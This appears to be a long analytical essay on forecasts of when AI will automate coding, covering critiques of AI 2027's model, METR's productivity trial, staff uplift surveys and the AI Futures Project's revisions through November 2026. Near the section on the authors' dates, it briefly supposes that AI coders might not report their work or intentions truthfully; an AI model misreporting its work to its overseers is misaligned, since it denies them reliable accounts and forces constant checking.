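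The example with a start of 1.1x and an end of 5x shows why. Going back by just 6% of the distance to the superhuman coder lowers the multiplier to 1x, and going back by 40% lowers it to 0.6x. If the multiplier minus one grows at a constant rate instead, going back by 40% gives 1.02x, and the multiplier never falls below 1x.

titotal calculated that a curve of the published form could pass through 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025 only if it reached about 1.17x at the superhuman coder, which would be hardly any speedup. This isn't evidence against 5x for a superhuman coder. AI might help very little at first and a great deal later, and a multiplier that grows by a constant percentage can't represent that. The test does show that the published curve was wrong for the period in which anyone could check it, and it probably overstated the speedup in the years just ahead.

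titotal also objected to the description of some of the forecasts as "exponential". In these, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals if research proceeds at the 2024 pace. But the simulation applies the AI speedup to every forecast, so the doublings come faster and faster in calendar time. Lifland accepted that the authors should have made this clearer.

Removing the speedups entirely delays the forecast much more than any plausible change in the starting value would. When titotal removed them from the original version of the model that starts from RE-Bench, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder became four years later. Another run of the code without them put the median in March 2031, a little over two years later than Lifland's original. The two results may come from different versions of the simulation.

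The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, attributes the poor fit to the past largely to a bug in the interpolation code. Fixing it moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later and made the backward projection of the speedup look much better. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. They consider running a model backward a useful exercise but don't think it should decide whether to trust the model.

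The AI 2027 forecasters disagree with titotal about how much evidence a forecast needs before people act on it. titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual support or to match existing data, and thinks this one has neither. The forecasters reply that people have to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, such as whether to spend years in law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The interpolation error supports both sides to some extent. An outsider could find it because the forecasters had published their code, and nobody can check an intuition that way. But the forecasters missed the error before publication because they hadn't compared the curve with earlier years, including the ones for which they had their own estimate.

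## What AI 2027's authors changed after the slowdown result

METR published its slowdown result in July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out. Over the following months, AI 2027's authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. They also pushed back the date when they expected AI to take over coding. Most of the change in dates came from correcting errors and omissions in their own model rather than from METR's trial, and outsiders had started to find the errors before METR published.

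### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Across the quantitative predictions, it estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

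AI software R&D uplift was also behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate for early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of the year was now similar to their original one for the start of the scenario. AI 2027's dashboard gave 1.13x for April 2025 and 1.30x for December, so the revised December figure is presumably near 1.13x. The authors chose the original figures before METR published its trial. By the time of the grading they could cite both the trial and Anthropic's 2x staff survey, but they didn't explain how much either had changed their estimate.

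A corrected baseline makes a pace score hard to interpret. Suppose the authors now believe that uplift was 1.03x in April 2025 and 1.13x in December. The 1.03x is invented for the example. The pace then depends on how they calculate it:

| Method | Scenario | Revised estimates | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress along the scenario's path | 1.13x to 1.30x | only reaches 1.13x | 0% |
| Increase in uplift | 0.17 | 0.10 | 59% |
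| Doublings of uplift minus one | 1.2 | 2.1 | 175% |

The same two estimates can therefore make it look as if uplift stood still or grew much faster than predicted. A score near zero would mostly reflect the authors' initial overestimate, so it would be very weak evidence about how quickly AI tools improved during 2025.

One online discussion of the grading gives a figure of about 17% for uplift, but it is unclear whether this is the pace score. If it is, uplift grew as much in eight months as AI 2027 had expected in about six weeks, and was about 1.16x in December 2025.

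A score that low would noticeably reduce the overall pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the group averages across categories to avoid overweighting them, which gives more weight to categories with few predictions. If uplift were one of five equally weighted categories and scored 17%, leaving it out would raise the overall pace from 65% to 77%. At 65%, the takeoff that AI 2027 set in 2027 would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 77%, it would start about five months earlier.

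The comparison for time horizons also depended on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had shared in a graph. The second figure is lower because the graph contained an error.

One reader expected uplift and time horizons to rise together, and was surprised that uplift had scored so badly when time horizons had kept up. The reader suspected that the authors were underestimating uplift, and noted that almost all the evidence apart from METR's trial was self-reported. The correction to the baseline could explain much of the difference even if the two trends had not really diverged. The group later reassessed the predictions, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 70–90%.

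### Today's uplift in the December 2025 model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's timelines and takeoff models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating time horizons to find how much effective compute one requires, then simulating how quickly effective compute grows to that level. Today's coding uplift affects only the simulated growth, so a lower estimate of uplift slows that growth without changing how much effective compute is required.

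In the simulation, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder milestone. The AI Futures Project uses its estimate of present-day uplift to set one of the three adjustable parameters in this part of the model. The model's website listed that estimate as 1.6x, meaning that AI helped as much as having 1.6 times as many software engineers, plus the staff needed to coordinate them. The group later corrected the figure to 1.8x.

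This isn't the speed factor that a trial measures, because extra engineers help less than faster ones. The model takes roughly the square root, so 1.8 times as many engineers amounts to coding about 1.34x as fast. It then combines coding speed with experiment compute:

$$X = \left[a\,K^{\rho} + (1-a)\,G^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$X$ is the rate at which the company runs experiments, $G$ is coding speed and $K$ is experiment compute, adjusted for diminishing returns. All three are relative to the same company without AI assistance. The median estimate for $\rho$ is −0.155, so faster coding only partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Multiplying $X$ by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, gives the company's research effort.

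The remaining parameter, $a$, determines how much unlimited coding could achieve. Lifland discussed this with Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He recalled that the model gives an uplift of about 15x if coding becomes infinitely fast while research taste stays as it is. That implies an $a$ of about 0.66. The table uses this value and assumes that AI can do unlimited amounts of any coding task it has automated, with no change in chips or research taste:

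| Share of coding tasks automated | Equivalent number of engineers | Coding speed | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.8x | 1.34x | 1.10x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.19x |
| 80% | 11x | 3.3x | 1.48x |
| 95% | 89x | 9.5x | 2.0x |

The top row is the model's estimate for the present. Its software uplift of 1.10x is close to the 1.13x that AI 2027 gave for April 2025, as expected from the February grading. The other rows are rough because the 15x limit is very uncertain: the group's 90% interval for it is 2x to about 200x.

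In a footnote, the December post cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers reported productivity gains above 100%, and METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The group concludes that AI probably already speeds up research, but that the size of the effect is unclear. The 1.34x coding speed lies between METR's 0.84x and the gains in the Anthropic survey. The post doesn't derive it from either, so it is best treated as a judgment made in light of conflicting evidence.

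### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's median parameters, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. This comparison uses the version of the original model in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. If each doubling is equally hard, the original date is September 2028 and the delay is 3.25 years instead of five. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger figure as follows:

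| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to software progress | 1 year |

The parameter updates reflect new evidence most clearly. About 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the original model predicted. This evidence concerns what AI can do by itself, not how much it helps developers. The evidence also leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% time horizon, which would have pointed toward an earlier date.

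The projections for computing power and staff changed because companies can't keep expanding at their current rate. Lifland told Filan that growth in investment and chip production would have to slow within a few years unless AI had automated a lot of work by then. He thought Anthropic's research staff had been roughly tripling, or growing even faster, and that this couldn't continue into the 2030s. If these inputs grow more slowly, a company takes longer to reach the effective compute that a superhuman coder requires.

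The original model counted labor as the only input to software progress. If the model includes compute for experiments, slower growth in a company's chip supply also slows its software progress.

The contributions partly depend on each other. For example, if AI assistance speeds up research less, an error in how the model handles that speedup changes the forecast by less. Making the same changes in a different order could therefore divide the five years differently.

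### The two errors behind the largest delay

The original model assumed that a 2x software uplift doubles the speed of software progress for as long as the uplift lasts. But uplift compares a company's progress with and without AI at one moment, not its progress now with its progress several years earlier, when easier improvements were still available.

Lifland gave Filan the extreme example of an AI with a millionfold uplift, which would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their maximum efficiency. The same AI would speed up research enormously if it existed today.

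Suppose that, without AI, a company's research effort and accumulated research both double every year, and each doubling of accumulated research brings one step of progress. The company then advances one step a year. Now suppose AI makes its research effort permanently twice what it would otherwise be. Under the original assumption, the company advances two steps a year, so after five years it is five steps ahead of where it would have been without AI. But doubling the effort can at most double the accumulated research, so the company can never get more than one step ahead. It is about 0.6 steps ahead after one year and 0.98 steps ahead after five.

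The company's rate of progress stays higher only if uplift keeps growing. The original takeoff forecast avoided this mistake. It estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next, so the estimate already included the growing difficulty of research before the authors applied the uplift.

The other error was in the interpolation between the present and the superhuman coder. In the earlier example, the original rule raised uplift from 1.1x to 2.35x by the halfway point. The new model's intermediate values are much lower. In the table based on its median estimates, the speedup in software progress doesn't reach 2x until AI has automated about 95% of coding tasks. Higher uplift in the middle years makes the forecast date earlier because the company gets through the remaining work faster.

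The AI Futures Project attributes about half of the difference in intermediate uplift to a bug in the interpolation code, and the other half to its original choice of interpolation method, which was more optimistic than the new model. Unlike the bug, that choice was a judgment about how useful partly automated coding would be, and evidence about productivity could in principle have influenced it.

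### A slower takeoff

The December model also predicts a slower takeoff after the superhuman coder. The reason is a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which the group expects to drive any very fast takeoff. It asks whether better research taste alone, without more chips or faster coding, could make each doubling of uplift quicker than the one before. With $b$ for the length of each doubling relative to the previous one, the condition is

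$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1} < 1$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in METR's simpler timelines model. The parameter $m$ measures how much research taste improves as software becomes more efficient. Each tenfold increase in software efficiency multiplies research effort by $10^m$ through better taste, but requires $10^\beta$ times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$.

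The median estimates are 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. The result is very uncertain, because successive doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations. Takeoff can also be fast without meeting the condition, since the full model includes growth in computing power.

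To estimate $m$, the group surveyed people about how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. It also looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields. Lifland told Filan that essentially nobody had published research on how AI's research taste improves. METR's trial couldn't have provided that evidence, because it measured how quickly developers finished tasks they had already chosen.

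### Whether the trial lengthened the timelines

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that AI 2027's authors had moved their forecast to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says these articles exaggerated the change. Some compared 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, with the median of the new forecast. A median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo results that the model had produced with Lifland's parameters.

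The group's own record gives the median year in which each author expected AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

These are the authors' overall views, which also account for factors the models leave out. The best evidence that the trial affected these views is Lifland's note on his July 2025 revision. He moved his median from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the timelines model "and downlift". Downlift is the opposite of uplift, so he was presumably referring to METR's slowdown result, published that month.

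The note doesn't divide the two years between these causes. Correcting for diminishing returns and the interpolation bug had together delayed the model's forecast of a superhuman coder by 17 to 22 months. If Lifland added that whole delay to his own forecast, the trial could account for little of his 24-month revision. But he may have added only part of it, because he had already allowed for errors in the model. That was part of the reason his own median in April was 2030, when the medians from the model's two versions were 2027 and 2028. If he had already allowed for some of the correction, the trial could explain more of the July revision.

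His next revision, from 2033 to 2035, followed intermediate results from the new model. Kokotajlo's record doesn't mention the trial. In August 2025, he gave his new median after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose reasoning he broadly agreed with. In November, he explained that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027.

The AI Futures Project says that improvements in modeling changed its views more than new empirical evidence did. The order of events supports this, since Lifland's correction for diminishing returns in May 2025 and titotal's critique in June both came before METR's trial results. Lifland also told Filan that another critic, Peter Johnson, had led him to problems in the model before titotal did.

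The structure of the new model is further evidence that the trial could have had only a small direct effect on its dates. In the example of the company whose research effort doubles every year, a permanent software uplift of 1.10x would put it at most about seven weeks ahead, so someone who concluded from METR's trial that AI gave no help in 2025 would delay the forecast by about seven weeks. The full effect could be larger, because the estimate for today also influences the estimates for later years. Even so, automating half of all coding tasks makes software progress only 1.19x as fast in the earlier table, so there is little speedup to remove until AI automates nearly all coding.

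The trial may have affected the new model indirectly by making the authors more skeptical of partly automated coding when they designed it. Their published explanations don't confirm this, and any such effect would be hard to separate from that of titotal's critique, which led them to examine the same part of the forecast. The trial did not add five years to the forecast, but it did have some influence on the authors, according to Lifland's own note.

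### The April 2026 update

In April 2026, the group moved its dates earlier because of new time-horizon data and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6, not because of a productivity study. METR's follow-up experiment had been available since February, but its results were too unreliable to provide much evidence about the size of any change.

Lifland had told Filan before the update that his median for an Automated Coder, then 2032, might move earlier because of Opus 4.6 and the growth of Claude Code's revenue. Filan put METR's latest 50% time horizon at about 14 hours, and Lifland guessed it had been about two hours a year earlier. Those rough figures imply a doubling about every 4.3 months.

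Kokotajlo had shown in December how much a change in that trend could matter. If time horizons grow exponentially, with later doublings no easier than earlier ones, his parameters gave an Automated Coder in 2034. Changing only the doubling time, to about four months, brought the date forward to 2030. No plausible revision of today's uplift could move this model's forecast by nearly that much.

The authors nevertheless wanted to rely more on uplift, partly because time horizons were becoming harder to measure. Kokotajlo wrote in December that with a reliable trend in coding uplift, he would at least re-estimate the model's parameters, and perhaps rebuild the model around uplift. Lifland told Filan that he had hoped to do something similar, but was disappointed that METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI.

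## The August 2026 forecast: extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began forecasting the Automated Coder directly from coding uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead explained the change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The change made productivity evidence much more important to the group's forecasts. In the December model, current uplift affected only how quickly effective compute grew, and assuming that AI gave no help in 2025 might have moved the forecast by only weeks. In the simplest version of the August forecast, lowering the estimate of current uplift from 2x to 1.2x delays the Automated Coder by almost a year.

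### Why the group preferred uplift

To extrapolate time horizons, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the group isn't sure any finite horizon would be enough. If one forecaster requires a work-month and another ten work-years, their targets differ by a factor of 120, or almost seven doublings. At four months per doubling, their dates would be more than two years apart. Forecasters also disagree about whether later doublings come more easily than earlier ones.

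The target for uplift is less uncertain than the target for time horizons. The group's simple model uses 20x and its full model implies 32x, only 0.7 doublings higher. The group also expects uplift minus one to grow more steadily than time horizons as effective compute rises. However, uplift is harder to measure.

The group added a revenue-based method at the same time. It fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for models across many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group extended this curve and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first gets an Automated Coder.

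Revenue is only loosely connected to coding ability. It can rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, for instance, even if its models don't improve. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post trusted this method least, because much of 2026's AI revenue came from corporate pilot projects and from computing deals that the sellers had financed. The AI Futures Project tried to allow for such problems by assuming slower growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project's median estimate for current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months instead of 12.

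Each author combines the three methods with personal weights, and uplift gets the most weight.

### The three-parameter model

The simple model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

$$\text{months to Automated Coder} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the doubling time in months, $U_{\text{now}}$ is today's coding uplift and $U_{\text{target}}$ is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians are 5 months for $D$, 2x for $U_{\text{now}}$ and 20x for $U_{\text{target}}$. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

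Kokotajlo sets his target below the full model's 32x because that model doesn't allow for using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. Raising the target to 32x adds three and a half months to the forecast.

One commenter on the August post questioned whether any speedup could show that a company was ready to fire its programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of coding work instantly and people must do the other 5% at their old pace. Coding is then 20x as fast, but a company without programmers would finish nothing. The objection is sound for the simple formula, which includes only the speedup. The full model also models whether AI can do every coding task, and it calculates the uplift when AI reaches that point instead of taking it as an input.

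### Where today's 2x comes from

Kokotajlo chose 2x after weighing a low experimental result against a high staff survey. METR's follow-up found 1.04x for new developers and about 1.2x for returning ones. He treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, since developers who expected a lot from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 survey found 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also privately given him an estimate of 1.7x, which covered AI R&D labor as a whole, so he presumed coding uplift alone was higher.

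If coding is half of research work and AI helps with nothing else, a labor uplift of 1.7x requires a coding uplift of 2.9x under Kwa's formula when $\sigma$ is 1, and 5.7x when $\sigma$ is 0. Kokotajlo's 2x coding uplift is compatible with Greenblatt's estimate if AI also speeds up the other half of the work, by about 1.45x when $\sigma$ is 1. That is possible, but Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was in engineering execution rather than research judgment.

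The table shows the months until an Automated Coder for each of these starting values, with the target held at 20x. The columns use the three doubling times the group discusses.

| Coding uplift today | Doubling every 2 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 18 | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2x | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 1.7x | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| 2x | 8 | 15 | 21 |
| 4x | 5 | 9 | 13 |

The evidence Kokotajlo cites for today's uplift is therefore consistent with any date from late 2027 to spring 2030, even if his doubling time and target are exactly right.

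The range is somewhat narrower after accounting for when METR collected its data. Suppose the follow-up's results describe November 2025, about halfway between its start and METR's report. If uplift minus one has doubled every five months since then, 1.2x had become 1.7x by August 2026, and 1.04x had become 1.14x. Counted from November 2025, the 33 months needed from a 1.2x start would end in August 2028, three months after Kokotajlo's date. The experiment's 1.2x is therefore closer to his 2x than it looks, provided that the returning developers are the better guide to AI company staff.

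The formula is extremely sensitive to starting values close to 1x. Lowering the starting value from 1.04x to 1.01x adds ten months, although no trial so far could distinguish the two values. At exactly 1x, the Automated Coder never arrives. METR's 2025 trial can't provide a starting value because its speed factor of 0.84x makes uplift minus one equal to −0.16, and repeatedly doubling a negative number never produces 19.

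A forecaster who believes that AI slowed developers down in early 2025 needs a different kind of curve. The forecaster could assume that AI saves more time as the years pass, and subtract a fixed amount for writing prompts and checking output. But METR's trial measured only the net effect, so the forecaster would have to guess both amounts.

### Rebuilding the doubling time

The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. Uplift rose from 1.25x with Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Mythos Preview in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. That rate would bring the Automated Coder forward to April 2027 if Kokotajlo's other two values are right.

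The AI Futures Project thinks a doubling time of two months is too short because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's version of the ECI. Because the group wants to know how much uplift comes with a given gain in capability, it replaced the model's actual release date with the date on which the old trend would have reached the same capability. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. At that rate, 3.6 doublings take about 12.5 months, so the adjustment in effect moves Mythos Preview from April to October 2026. The correction is reasonable if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but not if Anthropic's models had started to improve faster.

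Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time again, to five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. Redwood Research's published guesses are consistent with that impression. In April, Redwood put the uplift for research engineering at about 1.75x, not 4x. If uplift was 1.25x in September, then uplift minus one tripled in seven months, a doubling time of 4.4 months.

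The surveys also differ in their respondents and statistics, which is another reason for caution. The change from a median to a geometric mean may not matter much, because the two are equal when answers are spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. The change from heavy users to a larger poll could matter more, though the direction of the effect is unclear. Heavy users might report larger gains than their colleagues, which would mean the surveys understate growth. But starting from the 1.5x average in Anthropic's broader August 2025 survey gives a doubling time of 3.1 months.

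The doubling time is also sensitive to small errors in the September figure, because that figure is so close to 1x. The doubling time would be 1.6 months if the true September median had been 1.15x, and 2.4 months if it had been 1.4x.

If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, they still inflate the forecast's starting value, even though the bias cancels out of the growth rate. If Kokotajlo's 2x includes gains that people exaggerated twofold, the true uplift is 1.5x and the Automated Coder is one doubling of the gain, or five months, further away.

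If employees instead inflate the whole speed factor, the bias affects the growth rate too. For example, dividing both survey figures by 1.1 shortens the doubling time to 1.6 months. It also lowers today's uplift, so the two effects move the forecast in opposite directions.

If employees exaggerate their gains more over time, the true doubling time is longer than the reported one. For the surveys to be compatible with Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, employees who reported their gains accurately in September would have had to exaggerate them about 4.5-fold in April.

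Other estimates come from the same people describing two dates, so they aren't affected by a change of respondents. The table gives the doubling time each estimate implies, and from that the number of months needed to go from 2x to 20x.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time (months) | Months from 2x to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two surveys, as reported | 2 | 8 |
| The same, corrected for Mythos Preview's lead | 3.5 | 15 |
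| Amodei's two estimates, February 2026 | 3 to 3.8 | 13 to 16 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 | 21 |
| METR's 349 technical workers, March 2025 to March 2026 | 6.9 | 29 |
| 132 Anthropic staff, August 2024 to August 2025 | 9.1 | 39 |

Amodei was describing a company-wide speedup and METR's respondents were describing the value of their work, and both could grow at a different rate from coding speed. Still, Kokotajlo's five months is near the middle of the range. There is some evidence for any figure from three to seven months, and the choice changes the arrival date by up to 17 months.

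### How uplift sets the full model

The full AI Futures Model lets the doubling time vary. It uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. To define the curve, the group has to specify how much AI helps today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how capable AI must be to do all of them. When the group forecasts from time horizons or revenue, it sets this required capability directly. When it forecasts from uplift, it sets today's doubling time instead and uses the model to calculate the required capability.

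Two forecasters might agree that coding uplift is 2x today, but one thinks uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months and the other thinks it doubles every seven months. The first forecaster's curve is steeper and reaches 100% of tasks at a lower level of effective compute. The growth rate of uplift therefore helps determine how far away the Automated Coder is, whereas in the December model only time horizons did.

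Uplift grows almost exponentially while the milestone is far off, then faster than exponentially as the milestone nears, because people's remaining share of the work shrinks toward zero. Going from 90% to 95% automated halves that share, whereas going from 30% to 35% hardly changes it. The group made the S-shaped curve level off slightly above 100%, because a curve that leveled off at exactly 100% would always leave some coding tasks to people.

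The group also corrected a form of double counting that had become important as its estimate of uplift rose. Earlier versions treated the current pace of AI progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. If AI already makes progress 10% faster, for example, the observed growth in time horizons includes that 10%. Treating this growth as unassisted and then adding AI's contribution counts that contribution twice, which makes the forecast date for an Automated Coder too early.

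### The authors' different dates

Forecasts from all three authors assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Their overall views on the Automated Coder, which include factors outside the model, were:

| Author | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
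| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). With 2x and 20x in the simple formula, his new date corresponds to uplift doubling about every 3.5 months, Halstead's to every 6.7 months and Lifland's to every 9.5 months. These doubling times show roughly how fast uplift would have to grow to produce each date, but they aren't the forecasters' own parameters.

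Lifland set his forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he had done with AI 2027, and for possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its estimate of the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from about 70% to 60%. One of his reasons was that companies may not be able to trust what AI coders report or intend. People would then have to keep checking the AIs' work, and uplift could grow more slowly than it has recently, even as the AIs' technical skill improves.

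### What the agreement of three methods is worth

Time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the authors. They regard this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast is robust. The agreement struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head. He also noted that if events kept moving at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

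The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing beliefs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. Each method leaves the forecaster a lot of freedom. The revenue method requires guessing both an Automated Coder's revenue and a future growth rate, and the uplift method allowed Kokotajlo to choose 5 months when the survey calculation had given 2 or 3.5. Someone who had long expected an Automated Coder in about 2028 could easily choose parameters that give 2028 in all three methods, even without calculating the dates first.

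The differences among the authors' forecasts suggest that this happened to some extent. All three used the same methods and evidence, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart. If the evidence determined the results, it should have narrowed the differences between authors as well as those between methods.

The methods also share an assumption about how fast AI capability will grow. The group estimates how capable an Automated Coder must be from time horizons, revenue or uplift, then uses the same simulation to estimate when AI will reach that level. Suppose all three methods put the Automated Coder 30 ECI points away. At the group's figure of 15 points a year, AI would get there in two years under every method, or in one year if the index rose twice as fast. Agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence about the required capability, but not about the pace. New evidence about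 the pace overturned the forecast within three months.

### The November 2026 revision

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3x to 3x, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

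Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The result also depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

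Greenblatt's private estimate in August was also 1.7x, but for labor uplift, which has a much smaller effect than the same multiplier on overall progress. Under Redwood Research's formula, a labor uplift of 1.7x makes software progress 1.34x as fast and overall progress 1.23x as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts Greenblatt's own expectation for the year at 1.15x to 1.3x. For overall progress to be 1.7x as fast, the formula requires a labor uplift of about 3.7x. If METR is right, either uplift had risen very quickly since the summer or the August estimates were too low.

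In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported a far larger figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide acceleration. In Redwood Research's formula, a labor uplift of 12x would make overall progress 2.9x as fast, near the top of METR's range. If 3.7x is closer to the truth, the staff overstated their gains about fourfold, and a forecast that used 12x in the August formula would be two doublings, or ten months, too early.

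METR's findings also undermine the group's correction for Mythos Preview. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have been a one-time jump. If uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months on the old capability trend, it doubles every 1.8 months when capability grows 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the two-month doubling time estimated from the surveys before the correction. With Kokotajlo's figures of 2x and 20x, the Automated Coder would arrive around April 2027 instead of May 2028.

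The November post is mainly about a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and his colleagues all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. Uplift is no longer their main evidence. Extrapolating self-reported labor uplift gives mid-2028, the latest date of any method they list. They note that self-reports may overstate uplift, but an exponential trend may be too cautious.

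They also filtered the full model's simulations to those in which AI made progress 1.7x as fast by November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May made the date later, because uplift then grows less steeply than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7x. The filtered dates need more caution than the August ones. When an outcome occurs in only a few percent of a model's simulations, those simulations have unusual combinations of parameters, and nobody chose the parameters with their combined effects in mind. The authors offer several hypotheses about why the August model was wrong, but haven't settled on one.

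In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts like these greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. In the internal OpenAI data he cites, the length of research task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released as much detail. METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between Anthropic and its competitors.

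## Expert panels and independent forecasters

In August 2025, a month after its trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of what forecasters expected to happen if AI automated AI research. The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with very accurate records in general forecasting competitions. Five of the eight experts had a graduate degree in a relevant field or research experience in machine learning, and METR warns that the eight don't represent AI experts as a whole.

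### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth in effective compute multiplies from year to year, so fitting six years of growth into two means cubing the yearly growth factor. If it had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

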